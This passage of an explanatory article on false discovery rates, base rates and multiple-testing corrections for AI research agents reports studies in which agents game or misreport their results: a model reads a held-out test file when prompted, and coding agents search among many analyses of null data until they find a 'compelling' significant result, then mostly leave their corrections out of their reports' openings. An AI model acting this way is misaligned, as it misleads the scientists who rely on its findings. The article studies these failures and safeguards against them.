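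Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland accepted Ioannidis's algebra but not his claim to have proved something about the literature. In their longer reply, *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature* (2007), they disputed his inputs. Ioannidis assigned a *u* of 0.30 even to meta-analyses of good trials, and that value cuts the multiplier of the odds from 16 to 2.9. Without it, a positive finding from the exploratory epidemiological study would have a 62% probability of being true instead of 20%. In a shorter version, they called the argument partly circular, because the only kinds of study that ended above 50% were those to which Ioannidis had given a prior probability of 50% or more.

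They also objected that Ioannidis's formula treats all the practices covered by *u* as equally harmful. A trial of a heart drug might show no clear effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a clear one on heart function (p = 0.001). Researchers who published only the second result would be hiding the first, but the drug may well improve heart function. If they instead manipulated the data until the drug seemed to prevent deaths, they would be inventing a finding.

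Their other objection applies to any agent that reports only "rejected" or "not rejected". The formula for PPV gives the same answer for every p-value below α. Goodman and Greenland calculated what happens to a hypothesis with a 1% prior probability in a study with 80% power:

| What the scientist knows | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| p is exactly 0.05 | 2.7 | 2.6% |
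| p is 0.05 or less | 16 | 14% |
| p is exactly 0.001 | 99 | 50% |
| p is 0.001 or less | 274 | 73% |

The 14% in the base-rate table is an average over strong and weak rejections. If an agent reports exact p-values, readers can tell the two apart. A hypothesis that was initially unlikely can become likely if the evidence is strong enough and the p-value is valid.

Ioannidis replied the same year. He denied having claimed that no study can be convincing, since the PPVs in his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%, and said his equations work with any significance threshold. He added that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, a range where Goodman and Greenland also find the evidence modest. He argued that even without bias, PPV is probably below 50% for most research other than large or randomized studies. That estimate depends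 on the base rates he assumed, so the dispute was about π.

Published p-values suggest that medical journals do better than the title of Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* implies. According to *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, Jager and Leek collected 5,322 p-values from abstracts and estimated that 14% of the significant results were false positives. *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area* (Hall and Hendricks, 2020) applied the same method to more than 30,000 abstracts from 94 journals and estimated about 19% for general medicine and 26% for cancer journals. These estimates are limited because p-values alone cannot distinguish a true null from a very small effect, and because authors choose which p-values to put in an abstract.

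The 14% conflicts with the title of Ioannidis's paper more than with its contents, which include an estimate that 15% of findings from good randomized trials are false. Prestigious medical journals publish many such trials, usually of treatments that have already shown some promise, so one would expect a high base rate there. It doesn't follow that 14% of the findings of an agent searching a gene database would be false.

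### Is a hypothesis a draw from an urn?

The formula treats a hypothesis like a patient in a screening program. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces Ioannidis's model to the interpretation of diagnostic tests, where each person either has the disease or does not. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo objects to this analogy in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) because scientists do not pull hypotheses at random from an urn in which a known share are true. The claim that ZAP70 regulates IL-2 is either true or false, and the share of true claims in a collection that includes it is not the probability that it is true.

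The probability that a discovery is true also depends on the pool of hypotheses it is assumed to come from. POPPER's run on ZAP70 ended with an e-value of 30.7. Read as a likelihood ratio, that gives the hypothesis a 24% chance of being true if ZAP70 is one of 20,000 genes of which 1% matter, and a 92% chance if it is one of the benchmark's 70 hypotheses. An immunologist would use neither pool, because T cells are already known to need ZAP70 to respond to a threat, which made the hypothesis plausible from the start.

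Mayo also worries that judging research by its PPV can reward weak testing. If 90% of the hypotheses in a field are true and a researcher rejects nulls by tossing a coin, about 90% of the resulting discoveries will be true, even though none of the hypotheses has been well tested.

The coin toss shows that PPV cannot measure how good a test is, and an agent can raise its PPV by proposing only what everyone already believes. But a laboratory with 1,740 candidate genes needs to know what share of the candidates are true to decide how many follow-up experiments to pay for, whatever one thinks about the probability of a single claim. The urn model is also more realistic for an agent than for a scientist, because a fixed model with a fixed prompt can produce thousands of hypotheses in the same way. The share of true ones is then a real frequency, which a laboratory could estimate by testing a random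 sample thoroughly. Pollanen defines π similarly, as the probability that a hypothesis selected for testing is true, given how researchers selected it, and not as the share of true statements among all conceivable ones.

### What is known about π

Estimates of the base rate in psychology have been low. In 2015 Dreber and colleagues let researchers bet on whether published findings would replicate, and used the market prices to estimate a median prior probability of about 9% that the tested hypotheses were true. Johnson and colleagues (2017) fitted a statistical model to the results of 100 replication attempts and concluded that roughly nine out of ten hypothesis tests in experimental psychology examined negligible effects.

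Pollanen's figures of 10% for π and 35% for power imply that 44% of significant findings would be true and about 36% would replicate, matching the 100 replication attempts. This match provides less support than it seems to, because Pollanen took the 10% as a plausible value from Ioannidis's scenarios, and a π of 15% with a power of 25% predicts that 38% would replicate, which fits nearly as well.

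Clinical trials look very different. The rejection rate of a set of tests, together with a guess at their power, gives an estimate of the base rate:

π = (rejection rate − α) / (power − α)

Replication Index's *Meta-Science vs. Meta-Physics* analyzes 4,394 placebo-controlled trials from the Cochrane Reviews, a large collection of medical meta-analyses. It uses a model to estimate that 44% of the trials rejected the null hypothesis. If power was 80%, true and false hypotheses were about equally common. At the estimated power of 67%, true hypotheses outnumbered false ones by about 3 to 2. By Sorić's bound, at most 7% of the discoveries in these trials were false.

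The same calculation works for an agent that logs all its tests. The shop's rejection rate of 12.5% implies a π of 10% if its power is 80%, but 17% if its power is 50%. The estimate also assumes that the tests are valid.

The largest body of evidence on hypotheses written by language models is expert opinion. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, took the research questions from 121,640 preprints, had 26 language models propose hypotheses for them, and invited the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate the hypotheses. They obtained 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each scientist scored up to five hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. Social science hypotheses received the lowest probability ratings, although the differences between fields were small.

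A rating of 6 out of 9 does not translate into a base rate, and Bao and colleagues do not give one. Their raters gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own, and they knew they were reading machine-written text. They also saw only the most dissimilar proposals for their question, not a random sample.

In the survey, models rarely proposed hypotheses that predict the absence of an expected effect, such as "this drug does not raise the risk of stroke". Scientists proposed one in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had proposed one, no model did. An agent that almost always predicts an effect will have a low base rate wherever effects are rare.

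Such a habit could come from the literature that models are trained on. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, defines the null result gap as the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. In psychology, about 92% were presented as successful and 36% replicated, a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 60 points in drug discovery and 35 in cancer biology. These figures somewhat overstate the gap because some true findings fail to replicate by chance.

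A gap of this size would mislead an agent that builds on published findings. Suppose its tests have 80% power and an α of 0.05, and a follow-up idea is true 30% of the time if the finding behind it is true, and never otherwise. An agent that believes 92% of published psychology findings are true expects a π of about 28% and expects 86% of its discoveries to be true. If only 36% of the findings are true, π is 11% and 66% of its discoveries are true.

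Chauhan argues that AI systems also widen the gap, because search tools favor positive results, models smooth over mixed evidence, and automated reviewers favor confident claims. Chauhan multiplies three assumed factors, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, to estimate that these steps together amplify the bias by a factor of 2.18. Related research gives each assumed factor some support, but nobody measured them in a working AI scientist.

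### More hypotheses or better ones

Ioannidis concluded that findings are less likely to be true where researchers test more relationships and select them less carefully. The less careful selection causes the problem, because an agent that tests twice as many ideas of the same quality has the same base rate, π. The base rate falls when the agent runs out of good ideas and keeps testing. In a hypothetical example, an agent ranks its ideas and tests the best ones first, with 80% power and an α of 0.05. Of its first 100 ideas, 30% are true, compared with 5% of the next 900 and 0.5% of the last 9,000.

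| Hypotheses tested | Base rate | True discoveries | False rejections | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 100 | 30% | 24 | 3.5 | 87% |
| Best 1,000 | 7.5% | 60 | 46 | 56% |
| All 10,000 | 1.2% | 96 | 494 | 16% |

Testing everything finds four times as many true effects as testing the best 100. Testing everything may be the right choice if a follow-up experiment costs a few dollars, but not if it takes a graduate student a year.

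Pollanen considers a field in which half of the hypotheses have a 2% base rate and half have 18%. In this field, 64% of all discoveries are true, the same share as with a uniform base rate of 10%. Discoveries from the weaker half are true 25% of the time and those from the stronger half 78%, but the stronger half produces almost three times as many. Pollanen averages the two percentages without this weighting and treats the result, 51%, as a penalty for mixing. Mixing does hide which discoveries come from the stronger half, but an agent that records where each hypothesis came from can report the two groups separately.

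Ranking hypotheses before testing them works like an extra test. Suppose a ranking puts half of the 200 true regulators into its top 1,000 genes out of 20,000. It keeps 50% of the true hypotheses and about 4.5% of the false ones, which multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 11. The base rate among the top 1,000 is then 10%, and 44% of POPPER's rejections there would be true, compared with 7% without the ranking, but the other 100 regulators would go untested. The ranking also has to use different information from the test. If an agent picks genes because they stand out in the data it then tests, the same noise that got a gene picked can also make it pass the test.

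Language models may not be able to rank hypotheses that well. Bao and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models as judges, and none reached a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The models gave nearly every hypothesis a moderately high score, even when told to use the extremes of the scale. They were 2025 models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may do better.

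The team trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. In both biology and the social sciences, the trained model picked the hypothesis the scientist considered more probable 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the best existing alternatives and 50% for guessing.

That is useful, but much weaker than the ranking in the gene example. If a model, given one true regulator and one other gene, picked the regulator 67% of the time, and its scores for the two groups followed overlapping bell curves, the top 1,000 genes would contain about 30 of the 200 regulators. The base rate would triple to 3%, and about 18% of POPPER's discoveries would be true. Even this assumes that the model predicts the truth as well as it predicts what scientists believe.

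The base rate can also change over time, because agents like DiscoveryAgent choose their next hypotheses based on earlier results. Pollanen models such a chain by assuming, as in the psychology example, that a follow-up hypothesis can be true only if the finding behind it is. The base rate in each generation is then the previous generation's PPV multiplied by π_c, the probability that a follow-up to a true finding is itself true. If π_c times the leverage is 1 or less, the PPV falls with every generation. With a leverage of 7, a π_c of 10% and an initial base rate of 2%, it falls from 12.5% to 8.1%, 5.4% and 3.7%.

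With POPPER's leverage, π_c has to exceed 14% to stop the decline. At a π_c of 30%, the chain settles at 62% true discoveries, wherever it started. The model is crude because it ignores that real follow-ups sometimes succeed for reasons unrelated to the finding that inspired them. But it shows why an agent's memory should record how strong each result was, not only that the agent rejected the null.

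Finding regulators also lowers the base rate for the next search. After POPPER screens the 20,000 genes and sets aside those for which it rejected the null hypothesis, 84 regulators remain among about 18,260 genes, so the base rate falls from 1% to under 0.5%.

### When a convincing result is no evidence

A ranking or a test improves on the base rate only if it passes true hypotheses more often than false ones. Kamitani and Shirakawa apply this to anything that makes a result look convincing, such as a significant p-value, a realistic image or a well-written report. They replace power with the probability that the result looks convincing when the claim is true, and α with the probability that it looks convincing when the claim is false. As the second probability approaches the first, the multiplier approaches 1, and the share of convincing results that are true falls toward π, the share expected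 from picking hypotheses at random without testing them.

Their worked example is software that reconstructs what a person is seeing from brain scans. An image generator can produce a photorealistic picture even if the scan contributes almost nothing, so they suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, a multiplier of 1.06. If 10% of all reconstructions are genuine, then 10.5% of the realistic ones are. A stricter test requires the reconstruction to identify the picture the person saw among 100 candidates. If 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones pass, the multiplier is 90, and with the same 10% base rate, 91% of those that pass are genuine.

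Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that language models make the first situation more common because their training rewards text that people find plausible, whether or not it is true. A model can write a fluent explanation of why a gene such as LCP2 regulates IL-2 as easily when the gene doesn't regulate it as when it does. In their analysis, polishing the output or having the same kind of model grade it adds no evidence, and measuring the multiplier requires a negative control.

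Confounding can have the same effect even when the p-value is calculated correctly. Pollanen proves that if an unmeasured confounder biases the result toward the claim and does not shrink as the sample grows, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and PPV falls to the base rate, π. With a base rate of 10% and an α of 0.05, a very large randomized experiment has a PPV of 69%, while a very large confounded study has a PPV of 10%.

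Usually only some of the false claims in a search are confounded. Suppose that a fifth of them are, and that tests of those claims reject 95% of the time, as in the example of gene A and the T cells. Tests of the other four-fifths reject 5% of the time, so the agent confirms 23% of the false claims. With a base rate of 10% and 80% power, only 28% of its discoveries are true, compared with 64% if no claims were confounded.

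## What controlling the false discovery rate adds

The online shop tested at an α of 0.05, yet 45 of its 125 rejections were false. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) limits the average share of false rejections in the whole list, rather than the error rate of each test. The experimenter chooses the limit, and a procedure uses the results to set a threshold strict enough to meet it.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

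Suppose the shop tests ten changes and wants an FDR of at most 5%. The procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995 has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit: its rank, divided by the number of tests, times 5%.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Reject the null at that rank and every null with a smaller p-value.

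| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? | Estimated share false if the list ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | Yes | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.010 | Yes | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | 5.7% |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.025 | Yes | 4.2% |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | 6.8% |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No | 17% |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.040 | No | 43% |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | No | 64% |
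| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | No | 81% |

Rank 5 is the last rank marked "yes", so the shop rejects the first five nulls, including the one at rank 3, whose p-value was above its own limit. A plain threshold of 0.05 would reject six, and dividing α by ten to control the family-wise error rate would reject only one.

The last column shows how the rule works. If the shop runs *m* tests and rejects every null with a p-value of at most *t*, it should expect at most *mt* false rejections. Dividing *mt* by the number of rejections gives an estimate of the share that are false. At rank 5 this is 10 × 0.021/5, or 4.2%. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure gives the longest list for which this estimate stays within the limit. They also proved that with independent tests the FDR is at most the limit times the share of tested nulls that are true, whatever the p-values of the real effects look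 like.

The table below shows the results of applying the procedure, with a 5% limit, to 10,000 independent tests that would each have 80% power at an α of 0.05. The numbers are approximate averages, and those in brackets are for a fixed α of 0.05.

| Base rate | Threshold | True discoveries | False rejections | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.017 | 3,300 (4,000) | 85 (250) | 97.5% (94%) |
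| 10% | 0.002 | 390 (800) | 18 (450) | 95.5% (64%) |
| 1% | 0.00006 | 11 (80) | 0.6 (495) | 95% (14%) |

Controlling the false discovery rate keeps the share of discoveries that are true from collapsing when real effects are rare, and the procedure does not require the base rate as an input. However, the agent finds fewer real effects, as the third column shows. At a base rate of 1%, it finds about 11 of the 100 instead of 80.

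Independence is a strong assumption for an agent that runs many tests on the same table. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, note that the procedure also works when p-values are positively dependent. For arbitrary dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction divides the limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.9 for ten tests and 7.5 for 1,000.

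### Testing without knowing how many tests will follow

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure needs every p-value before it makes any decision. An agent like DiscoveryAgent chooses its next hypothesis based on the last result, and nobody knows in advance how many hypotheses it will test. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, credit Foster and Stine with the first solution, alpha-investing, in 2008. Under alpha-investing, the agent starts with a small error allowance, uses some of it on each test, and gains more whenever it rejects a null.

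LORD, a later method whose name stands for "levels based on recent discovery", sets the threshold for test *t* as follows:

α*ₜ* = γ*ₜ* *W*₀ + (α − *W*₀) × (sum of γ*ₜ*₋*ₛ* over every earlier test *s* that rejected its null)

Here α is the FDR limit, *W*₀ is the starting budget, and the γs are fixed fractions that add up to at most 1. The agent divides the starting budget among successive tests in shrinking portions, and each discovery adds a reward of α − *W*₀ that it divides in the same way. Sargsyan illustrates this with five made-up p-values, an α of 0.05 and a *W*₀ of 0.005. The first three γs are about 5.4%, 1.2% and 1.0%.

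| Test | p-value | Threshold | Where most of the threshold comes from | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | 5.4% of the starting budget | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | 5.4% of the reward for test 1 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | 1.2% of the reward for test 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | 5.4% of the reward for test 3 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | Later portions of both rewards | No |

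If the p-values are valid and each is independent of the earlier ones, the expected number of false rejections is at most the expected total of the thresholds the agent used on true nulls. LORD's thresholds never add up to more than α times the number of rejections, or α if there are none. With α = 5%, the expected number of false rejections is therefore at most 5% of the expected number of rejections, counting a run with no rejections as having one. Statisticians call this marginal FDR control. Bounding the average proportion of rejections that are false takes a longer proof and requires the null p-values to be independent of all the others.

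An agent that keeps finding nothing soon uses up almost all of its error budget. With these settings, its threshold for the hundredth test would be about 0.000002. Zhang and colleagues call this problem "α-death" and adjust their own methods to avoid it.

They also point out that the independence LORD-type methods need is rare in practice. Methods based on e-values allow weaker assumptions, and the simplest, e-LOND, works under any dependence. It rejects the null in test *t* if the e-value is at least 1/α*ₜ*, where α*ₜ* = α × γ*ₜ* × (1 + the number of earlier rejections) and α is the FDR limit. The example here uses the final e-values of the four published POPPER runs described earlier, in the order ZAP70, GRAP2, LCP2, RAB39A, with an FDR limit of 10% and γs of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20.

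| Test | Gene | E-value | E-value needed | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZAP70 | 30.7 | 20 | Yes |
| 2 | GRAP2 | 20.9 | 30 | No |
| 3 | LCP2 | 22.7 | 60 | No |
| 4 | RAB39A | about 1,000,000 | 100 | Yes |

POPPER rejected all four nulls. E-LOND drops GRAP2, a real regulator of IL-2, but would have kept it if the agent had tested it first. E-LOND keeps RAB39A, even though the test for that gene was irrelevant, because correcting for the number of tests cannot fix a wrong e-value.

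Xu and colleagues name language-model agents as a reason to improve these methods. They argue that an agent that repeatedly proposes hypotheses and analyzes data needs "statistical guardrails" to keep it from making too many false discoveries. Their methods reject every hypothesis that e-LOND rejects and sometimes more. They control a stricter quantity than the FDR: the expected value of the highest false discovery proportion that the growing list of discoveries ever reaches. A scientist can therefore look at the list at any moment, or stop the agent when the list looks good, without breaking the guarantee.

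### A budget written into the code

An agent may skip these corrections and simply compare each p-value with 0.05. Sargsyan notes that existing software for online FDR control computes the right thresholds but cannot make anyone use them. Sargsyan's system does the accounting in a Haskell program outside the language model's control. A single function tests each hypothesis. It receives the p-value, calculates the LORD threshold, makes the decision and updates the budget. Because Haskell has strict type checking, code that tests a hypothesis without updating the budget does not compile.

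In 100 simulated runs of 2,000 hypotheses each, of which 10% were real effects, testing everything at 0.05 gave an FDR of 41%. LORD reduced it to 1.1%, against a target of 5%, but power fell from 64% to 29%. The agent therefore found about 58 of the 200 real effects in a run instead of 128. Part of this loss comes from deciding on each hypothesis immediately. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which decides only after all 2,000 tests, would find about 40% of the real effects under the same assumptions, with an FDR of 4.5%.

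The simulation used valid p-values. In a case study, Sargsyan had the system test five possible improvements to a wine classifier. The t-test that Sargsyan had found invalid gave three of them p-values between 0.00004 and 0.00009, small enough to pass even LORD's thresholds. A valid permutation test on held-out data gave those three possible improvements p-values from 0.125 to 1, and the system reported no discoveries. On a larger artificial dataset, the system found all three real improvements and rejected neither of the two true nulls.

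To keep the p-values valid, the Haskell program also writes the Python code that loads the held-out data and runs the test, and the language model writes only the part that builds the classifier. Each hypothesis gets its own slice of held-out data, so an agent planning 100 tests can use only about 1% of that data for each. Sargsyan also checked whether a model could cheat by reading the held-out file. When the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the file's location and told it to load any test data it could find, every working program it wrote read the file. In a sandbox without the file, no program could read it. The released system does not use the sandbox yet.

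Sargsyan checked the proof of marginal FDR control by computer. For the full FDR, the computer-checked proof covers only thresholds that do not adapt to earlier rejections, and the adaptive case relies on the original pen-and-paper proof. The system also cannot stop a model from choosing a weak baseline, against which almost any change looks like an improvement. The nulls would then be false, so every empty result would count as a true discovery in the budget. A correlation produced by a confounder would count as a true discovery for the same reason.

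### An average over many lists

The FDR is the average false discovery proportion over repeated runs, and a scientist usually has one list of discoveries. Benjamini and Hochberg would have preferred to control the proportion in every run, but that is impossible when every null hypothesis is true.

The proportion of false discoveries in a single list can differ widely from the average. *Empirical Bayes Control of the False Discovery Exceedance* gives the example of a procedure with an FDR of exactly 10% that produces lists that are 20% false in half of all runs and entirely correct in the other half. The proportion varies most in short lists. With a base rate of 1% in the 10,000-test example, the agent reports about a dozen discoveries, of which 0.6 are false on average. If the threshold were the same in every run, about 56% of the lists would contain no false entry, a third would contain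 one, and 12% would contain two or more, which is at least 15% of a list that size. Dependence between tests increases the variation.

A stricter target, the false discovery exceedance, limits how often the proportion of false discoveries in a list gets too high. For instance, an experimenter can require that lists with 10% or more false entries occur less than 5% of the time. This is closer to what most people take "we controlled false discoveries" to mean, but it still applies to the list as a whole rather than to each discovery in it.

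### One entry on the list

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients, which compared 15 outcomes such as bleeding and death. A family-wise correction rejected three nulls, two about bleeding and one about allergic reactions. Their procedure also rejected the null that the treatments did not differ in hospital deaths, because its p-value of 0.0095 was below the limit of 0.0133. They concluded that they could now support the trial's statement about mortality "with appropriate confidence".

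But a doctor choosing a treatment cares mostly about deaths, and the result for deaths was the weakest of the four. The other three p-values, from 0.0001 to 0.0019, kept the estimated false discovery rate for the whole list below 5%, but the estimate for a single result can be much higher.

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, sets out a way to judge single entries. Each test statistic *z* comes from one of two groups, true nulls or real effects. Let *p*₀ be the share of true nulls, which is 1 − π, let *f*₀(*z*) be the density of the statistic under the null, and let *f*(*z*) be its density over all the tests together. The local false discovery rate is the probability that a null is true given its exact statistic:

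fdr(*z*) = *p*₀ *f*₀(*z*) / *f*(*z*)

Efron's main example compares the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without. For 17 genes, *z* lay between 3.1 and 3.3. If 93% of the genes were unrelated to the disease, chance would put 2.68 genes in that range, so about 16% of the 17 would be false leads. A smoothed version of the calculation gives 24%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit lists 60 genes, while a 20% cutoff on the local false discovery rate lists 51.

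For the shop's 1,000 tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 5% limit would report about 41 changes, about two of them false. The local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a particular change is false, is 1.2% for a change with a p-value of 0.00006 and 14% for one that barely made the list, with a p-value of 0.002. Someone who took "5% FDR" to be the second change's chance of being false would underestimate that chance by almost a factor of three.

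Many analysts attach a q-value to each result, which is the smallest FDR limit at which the procedure would still have rejected that null. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, show that a q-value should not be read as the chance that the result is false. In their simulation of 3,000 tests, 5% of them on real effects, about half of the nulls with q-values around 25% were true.

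The difference matters when a laboratory decides which results to spend money on. Suppose a false lead costs it four times what it gains from a true one. Xiang and colleagues point out that the laboratory should then follow up a result only if its local rate is at most 20%. Following up every result on a list with an overall FDR of 20% would only break even.

The local rate depends on the base rate π, which we don't need to know to control Type-I error. If the shop's base rate were 5% instead of 10%, the change with a p-value of 0.002 would have a local rate of 25%, and a base rate of 1% would make it 64%. With many tests, the shop can estimate π from its data. Nearly all p-values above 0.5 come from true nulls, and about half of true nulls have p-values in that range. The shop would see about 452 such p-values, which implies about 904 true nulls among its 1,000 hypotheses. With only 20 tests,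 chance moves the same estimate by about 20 percentage points in either direction, so an agent that runs a few tests per project cannot estimate π from them.

The estimate is also an average over all the tests in the pool, and a single hypothesis can differ from it. In an example from Efron, a gene has a local rate of 40% in a pool where 90% of the null hypotheses are true. The rate falls to 6.9% if earlier knowledge suggested an even chance that this gene's null was false. Xiang and colleagues define a version of the local rate without prior probabilities, as the relative frequency of true nulls among tests with the same statistic. They warn that it suits only someone who has no reason to distinguish between the hypotheses, and otherwise suggest using a smaller group of more similar ones. In his *Rejoinder* (2008) to comments on the article, Efron accepts a suggestion to use the FDR to choose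 the list and the local rate to grade its entries.

### Padding the list

An agent runs ten exploratory tests. The smallest p-value is 0.03 and the other nine are above 0.05. In this case, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 5% limit on the false discovery rate requires the smallest p-value to be at or below 0.005, so the agent rejects none of the null hypotheses.

Now the agent adds 90 hypotheses already known to be true, each with a tiny p-value. The exploratory result moves to rank 91 of 100, where the limit is 0.0455, and its null is rejected even though its data have not changed.

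The guarantee still holds. Even if all ten exploratory nulls are true, on average only 0.5% of the 91 or so rejections are false. But nobody is interested in the 90 known results, and the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one of the ten new nulls has risen from 5% to about 37%. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, credit Finner and Roters with showing in 2001 that a subset picked from an FDR-controlled list can have a false discovery rate above the limit.

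*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proves that if a user marks some discoveries as important without regard to their p-values, the marked ones keep the same FDR. The proof assumes that every rejected null is equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for the padded list, where selecting "the results we did not know before" does not use p-values but picks out exactly the entries that could be false.

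Padding can at most undo the correction in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because the p-value cutoff never exceeds the chosen 5%. Methods that also estimate the share of true nulls from the data have no such ceiling. *P > 0.05?* (2015), a post by statisticians on the blog Simply Statistics, gives a p-value of 0.8 a q-value above 0.99 when most of the other hypotheses tested are true nulls, and 0.0001 when nearly all of them are strong effects. The post calls it cheating to exploit this on purpose, but defends the behavior for related hypotheses, since if almost everything in a group is real, an uncertain member probably is too. That defense doesn't apply when the other hypotheses are unrelated to the one in question.

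An agent can do this unintentionally. It may confirm textbook facts to check that its code works, or test a known effect in a dozen slightly different forms, and count every result as a discovery. The same happens with an online budget. In Sargsyan's version of LORD, 90 easy discoveries in a row would raise the next threshold from its starting value of 0.00027 to about 0.009.

The simplest protection is to keep known effects out of the count. Goeman and Solari offer another, a method that lets the user pick any set of results, even after seeing the data, and gives an upper limit on how many are false. It tests combined nulls, such as "none of these ten effects exists", and rejects one only if it can also reject every larger combination that contains it. In the padded example, a standard test does not reject the combined null for the ten exploratory hypotheses, because 0.03 is well above 0.05/10.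 By this method, all ten could therefore be false, no matter how many known effects the agent adds.

### Lists with almost nothing on them

An agent that never rejects a null hypothesis has an FDR of 0, and one that rejects very few can meet any FDR limit without being useful. In Efron's prostate study, if 93% of the genes are unrelated to the disease, about 422 are related, but the list of genes with local false discovery rates of at most 20% contains only 51. Efron expected a rerun of the whole study to produce a different list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first.

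*Propose, Critique, Falsify* tests whether having teams of AI agents propose, criticize and try to refute scientific claims lowers the false discovery rate. The benchmark covers biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgments of novelty. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became much more cautious, and in many conditions they answered "uncertain" so often that they accepted no claims, which left the false discovery rate undefined. Benjamini and Hochberg set the rate to zero when the list of discoveries is empty, so under their convention those runs would have had a perfect score.

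In the same setup, GPT-5.4 instead accepted nearly every claim, and 75% of the claims it accepted were false. Having the models repeatedly revise their own answers raised the false discovery rate for every model in the benchmark. None of the models worked under an error budget like LORD's, so these results show only what agents do when they decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

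## When the agent chooses the analysis after seeing the data

LORD and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure both assume valid p-values. The guarantee behind a p-value applies to a test chosen without looking at the data. An agent that explores a dataset, tries several models and reports the most convincing one breaks that condition, even if it calculates every number correctly and hides nothing.

### One test run, several tests possible

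Suppose the online shop tries a new page layout that changes nobody's behavior. Its agent looks at new and returning visitors separately, sees a clearer gap between the layouts among returning visitors, and tests that group at the 0.05 level. It runs only this test and reports it honestly, but if chance had put the clearer gap among new visitors, it would have tested them instead. The agent therefore reports an effect whenever either group would have given a significant result, which happens in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of such experiments, almost twice the intended 5%.

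Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths. It can arise even when the researcher stated the hypothesis in advance and did not fish for results, because different data would have led to a different analysis. Counting the tests an agent ran therefore understates the problem. Methods for selective inference try to keep error rates valid when the data influenced the choice of what to test or report.

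In *Inference after coding agents*, three economists gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna survey answers from 46 countries and asked, in the voice of a pro-immigration think tank, for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for the welfare state. Luna ran the same regression on six survey questions. In its log, it described the later runs as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then led its report with the question about support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate".

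### Four agents and a program that did nothing

The economists also measured how often this kind of choice produces a false finding. They simulated 100 randomized trials of an imaginary employment program, each with 2,000 participants. The program had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, which were measured after six and twelve months. A codebook fixed the type of regression, but the agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and the control variables. The economists told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and that it should discuss how exploratory the finding was.

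In the table, the last two columns are shares of the significant findings.

| Agent | Reported a significant finding | Tests it said it ran (median) | Corrected for them | Put the correction in the report's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

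The tests were individually sound. Luna had written programs for trials like these, and when the economists ran them on new datasets with no effect, each rejected the null 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The false findings came from choosing among tests. Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 tests, and 18 independent tests of true nulls produce at least one significant result 60% of the time. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, and an agent can easily find that many by testing men, women, parents and each of the four sites separately.

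The prompt contributed to the high rates because it asked for a finding, not whether there was one. Liu's agents, which had a yes-or-no question about investment returns, reported far fewer false successes. Simulated data did not cause the high rates, though. The economists repeated the experiment with data from three published studies, on a workplace wellness program, a financial-information video for mothers and consumers' ethical choices. They shuffled the treatment labels or invented a treatment, and Luna still reported a significant finding in 97% of 102 datasets.

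### Why the agents' own corrections fail

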